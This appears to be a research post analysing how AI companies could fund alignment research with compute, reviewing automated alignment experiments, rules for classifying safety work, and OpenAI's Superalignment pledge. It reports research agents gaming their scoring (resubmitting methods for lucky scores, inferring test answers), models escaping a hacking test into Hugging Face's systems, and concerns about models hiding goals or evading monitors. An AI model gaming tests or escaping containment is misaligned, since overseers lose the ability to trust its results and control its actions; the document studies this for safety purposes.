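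The value that customers place on extra service pushes in the opposite direction. If that value rose with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the break-even share would be 240 percent. Customers' losses would grow quickly as more compute was taken from them, so capabilities research would be the better source. Gan cites estimates that demand for tokens falls by slightly more than one percent when the price rises by one percent. These estimates would imply that the value levels off even faster, but they are for the short run, and customers may respond more over longer periods.

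### One company's accounts

The share of compute that already goes to capabilities research is easier to check than the other assumptions. Gan finds that if this share is above about 64 percent, capabilities research is the better source of compute however much customers could use, because losing 10 MW delays the research less when its share is that large. With flat compute, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 62 percent.

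Anthropic seems to be above that turning point. At least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that on these accounts any extra safety compute should come from capabilities research. The corresponding figure for 2025 was 62 percent, just below the turning point.

But that 73 percent covers more than capabilities research. It includes free users, on whom Anthropic spent at most $640 million by Tom's Hardware's estimate, or 7 percent of the total. That leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of this went to safety, as in Anthropic's sample week in July, about 62 percent remains, which is almost exactly the turning point. The true share for capabilities research would be lower if much of the internal use had nothing to do with research, or higher if free users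 cost less than the estimate. Gan accepts that it could be below the turning point.

The share of compute that goes to research and development varies between companies and from year to year. Gan cites estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, but only about half in 2025. A rule that named one source of compute for alignment research at every company would therefore be wrong for some of them in some years.

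Gan also infers from Anthropic's compute shortage that a company that turns away paying customers to keep chips in research must value that research above the revenue it gives up, partly because it wants to stay ahead of rivals. A regulator would also count the risk of catastrophe, so it would value extra capabilities research less than the company does. This strengthens the case for taking compute from capabilities research.

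When the service limit is small, the source of the extra safety compute matters less than its timing. Gan's scenario starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which is a judgment taken from an AI Futures Project example, not an estimate from data. A constant 14.8 percent safety share, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers this to 58 percent. Using most of the extra compute early takes the same amount from customers and lowers the chance to 51 percent, because what researchers learn early protects against more of the later risk. Taking compute from capabilities research as well would lower it by less than one further percentage point under the best schedules Gan tested. At three times the service limit, taking compute from capabilities research lowers it by 2 to 8 points.

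### The revenue that customers bring

The commercial objection to taking compute from customers is that they pay for it. Gan's model has no prices, so it leaves out the effect of lower sales on a company's budget. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from compute that cost $2.4 billion to run for customers. If revenue fell in proportion, taking away a tenth of that compute would have cost the company up to $1.6 billion. It would still have had to pay for the chips, so its operating loss for the half-year, $693 million according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, would have risen to about $2.3 billion.

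Future bills make this more serious. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's cloud commitments could squeeze its margins if demand slows, since its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in mid-2026. Anthropic could absorb a modest loss for a while, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash flow for the half-year at $3.9 billion.

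The actual loss would probably be smaller than $1.6 billion, because demand exceeds supply and Anthropic could raise prices or drop its least profitable work first. If demand fell by only slightly more than one percent for each one percent rise in price, selling less at higher prices would leave revenue almost unchanged. That is more likely if every company has to cut back, because customers of a company that raised its prices alone could switch to a rival. Reducing free access would not reduce sales immediately, though it might mean fewer paying customers later.

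Taking compute from capabilities research also reduces revenue, but later. It delays better models, and a company that falls behind its rivals may lose customers to them.

Cutting service to customers reduces a company's later safety budget more if the company can still buy more power. With less revenue, such a company buys fewer chips, which leaves less compute for every use, including safety research. A company with a power cap could not have turned the lost revenue into more power anyway, though it would have less to spend on salaries and on replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

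## What does automated alignment research gain from more compute?

How much a safety team gains from extra compute depends on the kind of research it does. In some alignment research, an agent proposes a way to correct a model's behaviour, trains a copy of the model, scores it and tries again, so more chips allow more attempts. Other research has to wait for people to decide what to measure or whether to trust a result, and extra chips do little to speed it up. Experiments published in 2026 cover both kinds.

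### Searching for fixes

The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It tested whether agents could find training methods that correct ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), claims that a source doesn't support, and compliance with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

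For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of published methods, wrote up an idea and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result to a shared forum before trying again. The agents never saw the test questions. Another model read their code before each run and blocked any method that copied answers from a stronger model.

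The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. If the untrained model scores 0.6 on a benchmark and the trained one scores 0.8, the method closed half the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not worked on. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and to most of the simulated conversations run by Petri, a tool for provoking bad behaviour.

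Alongside these gains, instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered a model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions, but these ten passed because the test was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the drops.

The results also depended on having several good benchmarks. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team searched against a single benchmark and closed 71 percent of the gap on it. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, its best method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 percent on the other. In a larger trial on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents proposed 1,188 methods, and the winning methods produced almost no average improvement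 on benchmarks the teams had not searched against. More compute raised scores on the benchmarks the agents searched against but did not make the model safer in general.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both raised the safety score and passed the check on general abilities.

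On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. The second figure is an average over six people's proposals, and the agents' best method did only about 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents had about 150 scored attempts at each failure, and picking the highest of 150 noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at frontier companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

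An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips that trained the models. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own ideas.

### Earlier experiments and larger models

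Similar studies preceded the August one. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak with little human help. In April, Anthropic announced the results of *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), in which agents had to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. People may face this problem when they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

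Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including training compute.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the winning method transferred unevenly, scoring 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method made coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their simple way of scoring answers was at fault, and they tested only that one method.

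Chen and colleagues had more success with a large model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after its full training. However, the agent was trying to improve the model's score on the same Petri audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on other tasks.

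### Why more agents don't bring proportionate gains

More compute makes it possible to run more agents, but agents working on the same problem tend to have the same ideas. In the August study, 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used one published technique. Starting five agents from five different human ideas widened the search at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods.

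Wen and colleagues found a partial remedy. The nine agents progressed much faster when each was given a different, deliberately vague starting point than when all nine started alike. Detailed ideas prepared in advance worked badly, which may be why the human ideas didn't help in August. Sharing results also seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap, down from 23.3 percent, although each figure comes from a single run.

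Even without duplication, a search has diminishing returns. If the quality of each attempt were an independent draw from a bell curve, the best of 200 attempts would be, on average, only about 10 percent further above the mean than the best of 100. Agents can beat this by learning from earlier attempts, as they did in both studies, or fall short of it by repeating each other. A safety team that doubled its number of agents should therefore expect a better result from the same search, but not one twice as good.

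### Work that needs many chips

Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. The August experiments are consistent with this. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and each took half a chip-hour to train, for a total of about 800 chip-hours. The example company's safety team, with 45,000 H100-equivalents, could supply that in about a minute. This estimate excludes scoring and the chips that ran the agents, but it suggests that a shortage of chips did not limit such experiments.

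The experiments used little compute partly because the models were small. Most had 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In a further trial, Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another 12 on one with 72 billion. Each attempt takes more compute as models grow, and a company may have to test a method on a frontier model before trusting it.

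Researchers need many more tests to check for rare failures. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 times, they need 300,000 tests without a failure, and the compute rises in proportion.

Tests also become expensive when a failure appears only during long tasks. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may emerge only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would get far fewer attempts than with 30-minute training runs. If each test took two days and cost $4 an hour, 300 tests would cost about $58,000 and 300,000 would cost about $58 million. A safety team could use a lot of extra compute on such tests.

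Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can also take a lot of compute. Some researchers train a second network to translate a model's internal activity into concepts that people recognise. To do this for a large model, they have to run the model on a great deal of text and record its activity.

Better methods could reduce the compute this research needs. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen, and training a model to predict which experiments will work. Either would let a company with capped power learn more from the same supply.

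### Research without a reliable score

Agents do much worse when there is no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper, with authors at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is receiving unfamiliar data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus credits for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

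They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to faulty machines and hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most promising ideas after small tests and drew sweeping conclusions from the negative results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five.

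Neither agent was short of compute. One spent just over a third of its model-use budget and the other about 40 percent, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use the rest. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research design.

A company with plenty of compute could run a hundred agents on the same question and keep the best paper, but only if it could tell which paper was best. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, in agreement with the human experts. But both final papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether that reviewer would have recognised a good one.

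This evidence comes from two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got similar results, and plan to try newer models.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect more of this trouble in alignment than in capabilities research. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they can't. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure it on a benchmark and adjust. Alignment researchers want to know how a model would behave in situations too dangerous to test, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and must judge how well the results apply to the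 real case. If they judge wrongly, a company may find out only after it has released the model.

Additional studies reduce this uncertainty much less if their errors are correlated. The average of 100 studies with independent errors typically has one tenth the error of a single study. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has 71 percent of the error of a single study, and thousands more studies would barely reduce it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be more alike than people's, because the agents share training and internal parameters. Agents that learn from human approval may also make mainly the mistakes that reviewers fail to notice. Extra compute could then make a company more confident without making its models safer.

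People also have to read what the agents produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any single result becomes too hard for experts to understand. A reviewer who spent an hour on each of the 1,601 methods in the August study would need about 40 working weeks.

Reviewers also have to look for cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in most of these, agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In the April study, agents worked out some of the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed.

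Both teams kept the work of checking their agents manageable. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method before seeing any result, and an automated monitor compared the description with the code. Wen and colleagues say they still spend far less time checking the agents' solutions than they would spend inventing them. They expect solutions to become harder to check later if companies reward agents only for results, not for explaining themselves.

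### Gan's learning curve

Gan's model assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute. Examples would be lessons from studying models that are already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so it doubles when the share quadruples. Relative to a company that gives safety research 5 percent of all its compute, the rate of learning at a share s is

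½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Doubling alignment research's share from 5 to 10 percent raises learning by about 21 percent, and tripling it to 15 percent raises learning by about 37 percent. In the example company, the first extra 50 MW accounts for 21 percentage points of that 37 percent gain, and the next 50 MW accounts for the other 16.

In the model, learning lowers risk by reducing the danger at every later level of capability. Gan set the speed of learning so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, again a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project's example. At that speed, a company with a 5 percent share needs eight months of research to halve the danger at any given level of capability.

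| Power for safety research | Share of all compute | Rate of learning | Months to halve the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 100 MW | 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 150 MW | 15% | 1.37 | 5.9 |
| 250 MW | 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |

These results follow from assumptions, and no experiment has measured the curve. If nine tenths of learning needed no compute, tripling the share would raise learning by only 7 percent. If only one tenth needed no compute, the gain would be 66 percent. The experiments found diminishing returns, consistent with Gan, but they provide little evidence of how fast returns diminish, because they measured scores on particular benchmarks, while Gan's curve describes the danger from a whole model.

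Automation probably makes extra compute more valuable than the curve implies. As agents take over work that people do without chips, such as reading transcripts of a model's conversations, more of what a company learns requires compute. The gain would still depend on whether people could check the agents' conclusions.

In Gan's model, learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. A safety team whose compute doubles every six months therefore learns no faster unless its share rises. This is reasonable if studying stronger models takes proportionately more compute. The distinction between share and number of chips matters less under a power cap, where total compute grows slowly. The basic curve also assumes that safety research does not make models more capable as a by-product.

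### Can AI systems take over the work?

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory blog, 2026) that models will get better at following people's intentions, being honest and working in large groups of agents only through repeated experiments. Researchers therefore need methods that reliably turn more compute into better alignment. Barak disagrees with people who hope that current models are already aligned well enough for a company to give them compute and leave alignment research to them, because he does not think the field is waiting for one clever idea that an AI could supply.

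Barak expects AI systems to help with those experiments but says they "will not be a magic bullet". He also thinks waiting for them is dangerous, because companies will keep using models for work where mistakes matter more, including capabilities research, before anyone has solved the problem.

Anthropic's experiments are the best available reply to Barak, although none was written as one. Wen and colleagues describe their agents as a way to turn compute into alignment progress, which is what Barak asks for. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggests that many cheap attempts might make up for the agents' weaker judgment about which ideas to try. If so, good tests would be scarce, not ideas. The work on the early version of Opus 4.8 comes closest to one model aligning a stronger one.

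But people chose the ten failures, decided how to measure them and set the rules the agents worked under. Anthropic says most alignment problems are less neat than the one its agents solved in April. These results are consistent with Barak's view that AI can do much of the experimental work while people still have to direct it, but they weaken any claim that agents are useful only for carrying out human ideas.

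Barak is more optimistic about measurement than Bowkis and colleagues. He reports that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, though not fast enough for the growing stakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such measures are only proxies and could mislead a company even if no model were deliberately hiding its goals. Barak agrees that alignment would be hard even to measure if models did start to hide their goals. The disagreement is about whether good scores today predict how a model will behave where nobody can safely test it, and running the same tests with more compute would not settle that.

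### Monitoring is a separate cost

Barak thinks it is good news that companies can use models to monitor other models, because he sees little sign that the models scheme or collude. OpenAI has since expanded this kind of monitoring. It introduced a new system for its riskiest work after some of its models escaped from a test of their hacking skills in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI says it will not charge customers for it.

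The 20 percent applies only to the covered work, not to all of OpenAI's compute. If the example company had to add such a system to a quarter of its capabilities research, or 125 MW, it would need another 25 MW. Covering all 500 MW would take 100 MW, twice the safety team's power. If the company instead fit the monitoring within the same 500 MW, research would keep 417 MW and monitoring would use 83 MW. With Gan's elasticity of one half and flat compute, the 18-month period would last about 1.7 months longer.

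The 100 MW used for monitoring would not advance alignment research the way the safety team's experiments do. A training method that reduces deception can be reused on the next model, while monitoring protects a company only as long as it runs. Researchers can study the incidents that monitoring catches, so a company could learn about safety this way without much dedicated compute. But if the company counted all 100 MW as safety research, it could report that its safety compute had tripled even though its researchers had received no extra chips.

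## Can alignment research be told apart from capabilities research?

The example company reports that safety research gets 50 MW, or 5 percent of its compute. Many jobs make models both safer and more capable, so that figure depends on which jobs the company counts. It could report anything from 1.5 to 8 percent for the same month of work, depending on how it classifies the jobs. A promise or law that sets a safety share therefore means little until someone decides which jobs count toward it.

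### Jobs that serve both aims

A model that follows instructions, including instructions to stop, is safer. It is also a better product and research assistant. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots in which people rank a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. The method helped turn language models into products that the public wanted to use.

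Interpretability raises a similar difficulty. Safety researchers use it to find hidden goals or signs of deception, but engineers can use the same tools to learn why a model keeps failing at a task, and so avoid failed training runs.

A safety team may write several hundred hacking tasks to find out how dangerous a model is. Each task comes with an automatic check of whether the model succeeded, which reinforcement learning also needs. If the capabilities team trains the next model on those tasks, the safety team's work will have improved the skill it was meant to measure.

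Better oversight can also produce better training signals. Anthropic's April experiment on training a strong model with a weaker model's answers is an example. A company could use the winning method to supervise systems that people can't check, or to make its models better at maths.

Research agents need software to launch experiments, read the results and recover from crashes, and both teams can use the same tools. If the capabilities team runs ten times as many experiments, it gets most of the benefit, even if the safety team built the tools.

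### Rules for drawing the line

The strictest workable rule comes from Dean and Larsen, who count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. Their core examples are running experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running agents that help with any of these. People and AI classifiers would work together to sort the logged jobs.

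According to the proposal, a precise definition is hard to write, and its own wording varies. Elsewhere, research doesn't count as capabilities research if its capability spillover, meaning the capability gains that safety research produces as a by-product, is "minimal". An interpretability project that occasionally helps an engineer would fail the "any positive effect" test but might pass the "minimal" one.

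In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) start with two requirements for a rule defining capabilities work. Restricting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies reframe their work to avoid the label, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all of these conditions. Westover and Sheffield don't go that far because they want companies to be able to spend their remaining compute on safety, and because they think outside access to models distributes power and spreads information about what the models can do. They suggest also counting narrow safety work or narrow product development as capabilities work if their narrower definition proves hard to apply.

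A company could instead classify each job by its purpose. Gan does this, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists alignment, interpretability, testing and evaluation as the parts of safety research. Researchers know the purpose of a job before it starts, so this rule requires no measurement. But outsiders see only the purpose the company states.

Classifying by team is simpler still. Dean and Larsen already want companies to log who owns each research job, and a company could add up the jobs that its safety staff own. The total would leave out safety work done by other teams and include anything the safety team did for those teams.

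A rule based on effect would divide each job's compute according to how much the job improved safety and how much it improved capabilities. Anthropic's September 2026 figures seem to classify work by both subject and effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic's safety category covers areas such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic counted compute as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason.

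Even with that treatment of ties, the figure could be high. If Anthropic classified whole jobs by whichever effect was larger, a job that was 55 percent safety and 45 percent capabilities would count entirely as safety. The label can also change between reports. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the same compute as going to "safety monitoring", which is an operational task, not the research that Infobae lists.

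### One month under each rule

Suppose the example company runs the jobs below for a month on its 550 MW of research compute. The last column is an invented judgment of how much of each job's benefit was to safety.

| Job | Team | Power | Stated purpose | Safety's part of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for rare deception | Safety | 15 MW | Safety | 100% |
| Interpretability tools, also used for debugging | Safety | 10 MW | Safety | 80% |
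| A grading model that later supplies training signals | Safety | 10 MW | Safety | 50% |
| Hacking tests that later become training tasks | Safety | 10 MW | Safety | 40% |
| Agent tools that both teams use | Safety | 5 MW | Safety | 10% |
| Training to follow instructions | Capabilities | 30 MW | Safety and product quality | 25% |
| All other research | Capabilities | 470 MW | Capabilities | 0% |

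The work is the same in every row of the next table. Only the rule changes.

| Rule | Safety compute | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is among the stated purposes | 80 MW | 14.5% | 8.0% |
| The safety team owns the job | 50 MW | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Each job divided by its effect | 40 MW | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| Safety only if it benefits more than capabilities | 25 MW | 4.5% | 2.5% |
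| No positive effect on capabilities | 15 MW | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| All work counts as capabilities | 0 MW | 0% | 0% |

The fourth rule applies a version of Anthropic's method to whole jobs. Dean and Larsen's strict wording gives the 15 MW, while their looser wording would give 25 MW if the interpretability tools had only a minimal effect on capabilities.

Classifying by purpose gives more than five times as much safety compute as the strict rule. A company could therefore double its published safety share just by changing its rule, and two companies that publish the same share could be doing very different amounts of safety research.

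### Measuring the effect

Classifying jobs by their effect comes closest to telling a regulator what it wants to know, but no one can do it accurately yet. A single job usually changes a model too little to measure. Chen and colleagues' check on general abilities failed to flag drops of up to 12 points in instruction-following, and it would have been about as bad at detecting a rise.

A company also needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in material it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8.

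Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it could show whether a research project improved the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Instruction training, grading models and hacking tasks mostly affect later training, when a company shapes how the model uses what it has learned. If a regulator relied on perplexity alone, a company could make its models much better at research through later training and still report no gain in capabilities.

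Safety benchmarks have a related weakness, because scores on many of them rise as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of dozens of models on general tests into one capability score for each model, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with training compute. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as safety progress.

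The models and many of the benchmarks in that study are old, and it doesn't cover agents that work for days. Barak observes that more capable models have recently also been better aligned by several measures, which fits the same pattern. This could be because capability brings some alignment with it or because safety researchers have improved their methods at the same time, and comparing successive models cannot separate the two explanations.

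Comparing one model before and after a safety method is applied avoids most of this problem. Chen and colleagues did this and found that safety scores rose while instruction-following got worse, so greater general ability probably did not cause the safety gains. Judged by its effects, most of that work would count as safety research even under a strict rule, though methods that stop a model from making unsupported claims may also make it more useful.

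A safety gain that correlates strongly with general capabilities is still valuable, because a model that lies less is safer whatever the cause. But if general progress would have produced the gain anyway, the gain is no reason to credit the compute that a company counted as safety research.

### How spillover softens the competition

If safety research also advances capabilities, moving compute to it slows progress less. Suppose every 10 MW of safety research advances capabilities as much as 2 MW of capabilities research would. The example company then has the equivalent of 510 MW working on capabilities before it moves 100 MW to safety research, and 430 MW afterward. With flat compute and an elasticity of one half, the move delays progress by 1.6 months, compared with 2.1 months if safety research didn't advance capabilities at all. If every 10 MW of safety research were equivalent to 5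 MW of capabilities research, the delay would be 0.9 months.

If the 100 MW comes from customers, capabilities research finishes on schedule without spillover, and 0.3 or 0.8 months early at the same two rates of spillover. A government that wanted more alignment research without slowing capabilities might welcome finishing early, but one that wanted time to prepare would have less of it.

Spillover also makes a fixed safety share harder to choose in advance. Gan finds that committing to a constant share has little downside when safety research does not advance capabilities, even if no one yet knows how productive that research is. The regulator in Gan's model limits lost service and allows no capability milestone to arrive more than 12 months late. With spillover, the same share delays milestones by a different amount, so the regulator doesn't know how large a share the 12-month limit allows.

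If capabilities research is cut very deeply, spillover from alignment research could contribute as much to capabilities progress as the capabilities research that remains. The AI Futures Project assumes this for its rule that leaves capabilities research 5 percent of compute. Spillover of that size doubles the effective compute, which makes research about 41 percent faster in Gan's equation.

A competing company with a fixed safety share has an incentive to prefer the safety projects with the most spillover into capabilities. If a better grading model and tests for rare deception counted equally towards that share, it would choose the grading model, even if the tests mattered more for safety. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook page, instead advises researchers to consider these side effects and to advance safety more than capabilities.

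### Booking capabilities work as safety

Spillover also lets a company relabel capabilities research as safety research. Suppose the example company promises 150 MW for safety research and a regulator accepts the company's own account of what its compute is for. The company can already count 80 MW, so it needs another 70 MW. Some of its other research compute goes to preparing training data. One filtering run can remove both text about how to build weapons, which makes a model safer, and badly written text, which makes it more capable. If the company calls 70 MW of this work safety research, it nominally keeps its promise without moving any chips. Capabilities research then loses no power, and avoids the 2.1-month delay that a real transfer would have caused.

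Classifying by team would not prevent this. The company could transfer the data engineers to its safety department and leave their jobs unchanged.

If safety projects get chips more easily, researchers will learn to describe the safety benefits of whatever they want to do, and those benefits will often be real. Dean and Larsen count misclassified capabilities work among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because companies can drift into it without meaning to deceive anyone.

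Their strict rule closes most of this gap because their list of capabilities work includes filtering training data. To count the filtering as safety research, a company would have to argue that it did not improve the model at all, and a rise in general benchmark scores would contradict that.

The strict rule could lead a company to abandon useful safety research because of its by-products. If the company faces a limit on capabilities compute, research on better oversight uses up part of that limit and competes with training a stronger model. Westover and Sheffield accept some mistakes of this kind because they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let work that speeds up AI progress escape the limit.

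### When a rough line is enough

Dean and Larsen argue that the exact definition matters little if companies cannot use compute outside the capabilities category to make large capability gains. Westover and Sheffield also reject the idea of a perfect measure, and add that it hardly matters how a rule classifies work that uses very little compute.

The argument is sound when the aim is a moderate slowdown. If the example company wrongly assumes that its 10 MW of interpretability research has no effect on capabilities, it undercounts its capabilities compute by about 2 percent. By Gan's equation, 2 percent more compute speeds up research by about 1 percent, which is much less than the uncertainty in the elasticity.

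The same mistake matters more as the limit tightens. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities research gets 19 percent of all compute and other research gets 11 percent. At the example company, those shares would be 190 MW and 110 MW. If its 30 MW of instruction training were counted as other research, it could use another 30 MW for capabilities work. That would bring its capabilities research to 220 MW and speed up progress by about 8 percent. Added to the 500 MW it uses for capabilities research now, an extra 30 MW would speed up progress by only about 3 percent.

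Small projects can also have large effects. If the 5 MW spent on agent tools let the capabilities team get 10 percent more out of its 500 MW, research would run about 5 percent faster. Counting the 5 MW as capabilities research would leave 5 MW less for other capabilities work, but it would not undo the gain. Westover and Sheffield are therefore right that classifying such a project correctly achieves little, but a limit on compute would still not account for its effect.

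A rough line is much less useful for measuring how much safety research a company does. Counting the 10 MW of interpretability as safety research barely changes capabilities compute, but it raises the strict safety total from 15 MW to 25 MW, an increase of two thirds. Because safety research is the smaller category, errors that are trivial for capabilities research can be large relative to the safety total.

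A company could avoid some of this by reporting mixed work separately. For the example month, it would report 15 MW of safety research with no known effect on capabilities, 65 MW of mixed work and 470 MW of capabilities research. A regulator who wanted to slow progress could add the mixed work to capabilities research, and one who wanted to know how much compute safety researchers had could look at what the 65 MW was used for.

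## What share do companies give to safety now, and what became of earlier pledges?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, whose goal was to find, within four years, ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the compute the company had "secured to date", over the same period. Ten months later it disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received the promised compute.

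### What the team received

OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget it revised every quarter. Kahn's sources said Superalignment received far less than 20 percent from this budget. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team its requests were refused, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

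These sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the other leader, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never went back to work at the company. Another source said the shortage dated from the team's first days.

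On either account, the public promise did not guarantee the team chips. The sources said Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to get compute for it.

Despite the shortage, the team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the same problem that Anthropic's agents worked on in April 2026. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

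Later in 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still upholding the pledge. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team's share had been 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. If that figure counts chips without adjusting for their performance, the team's share of the compute was even smaller.

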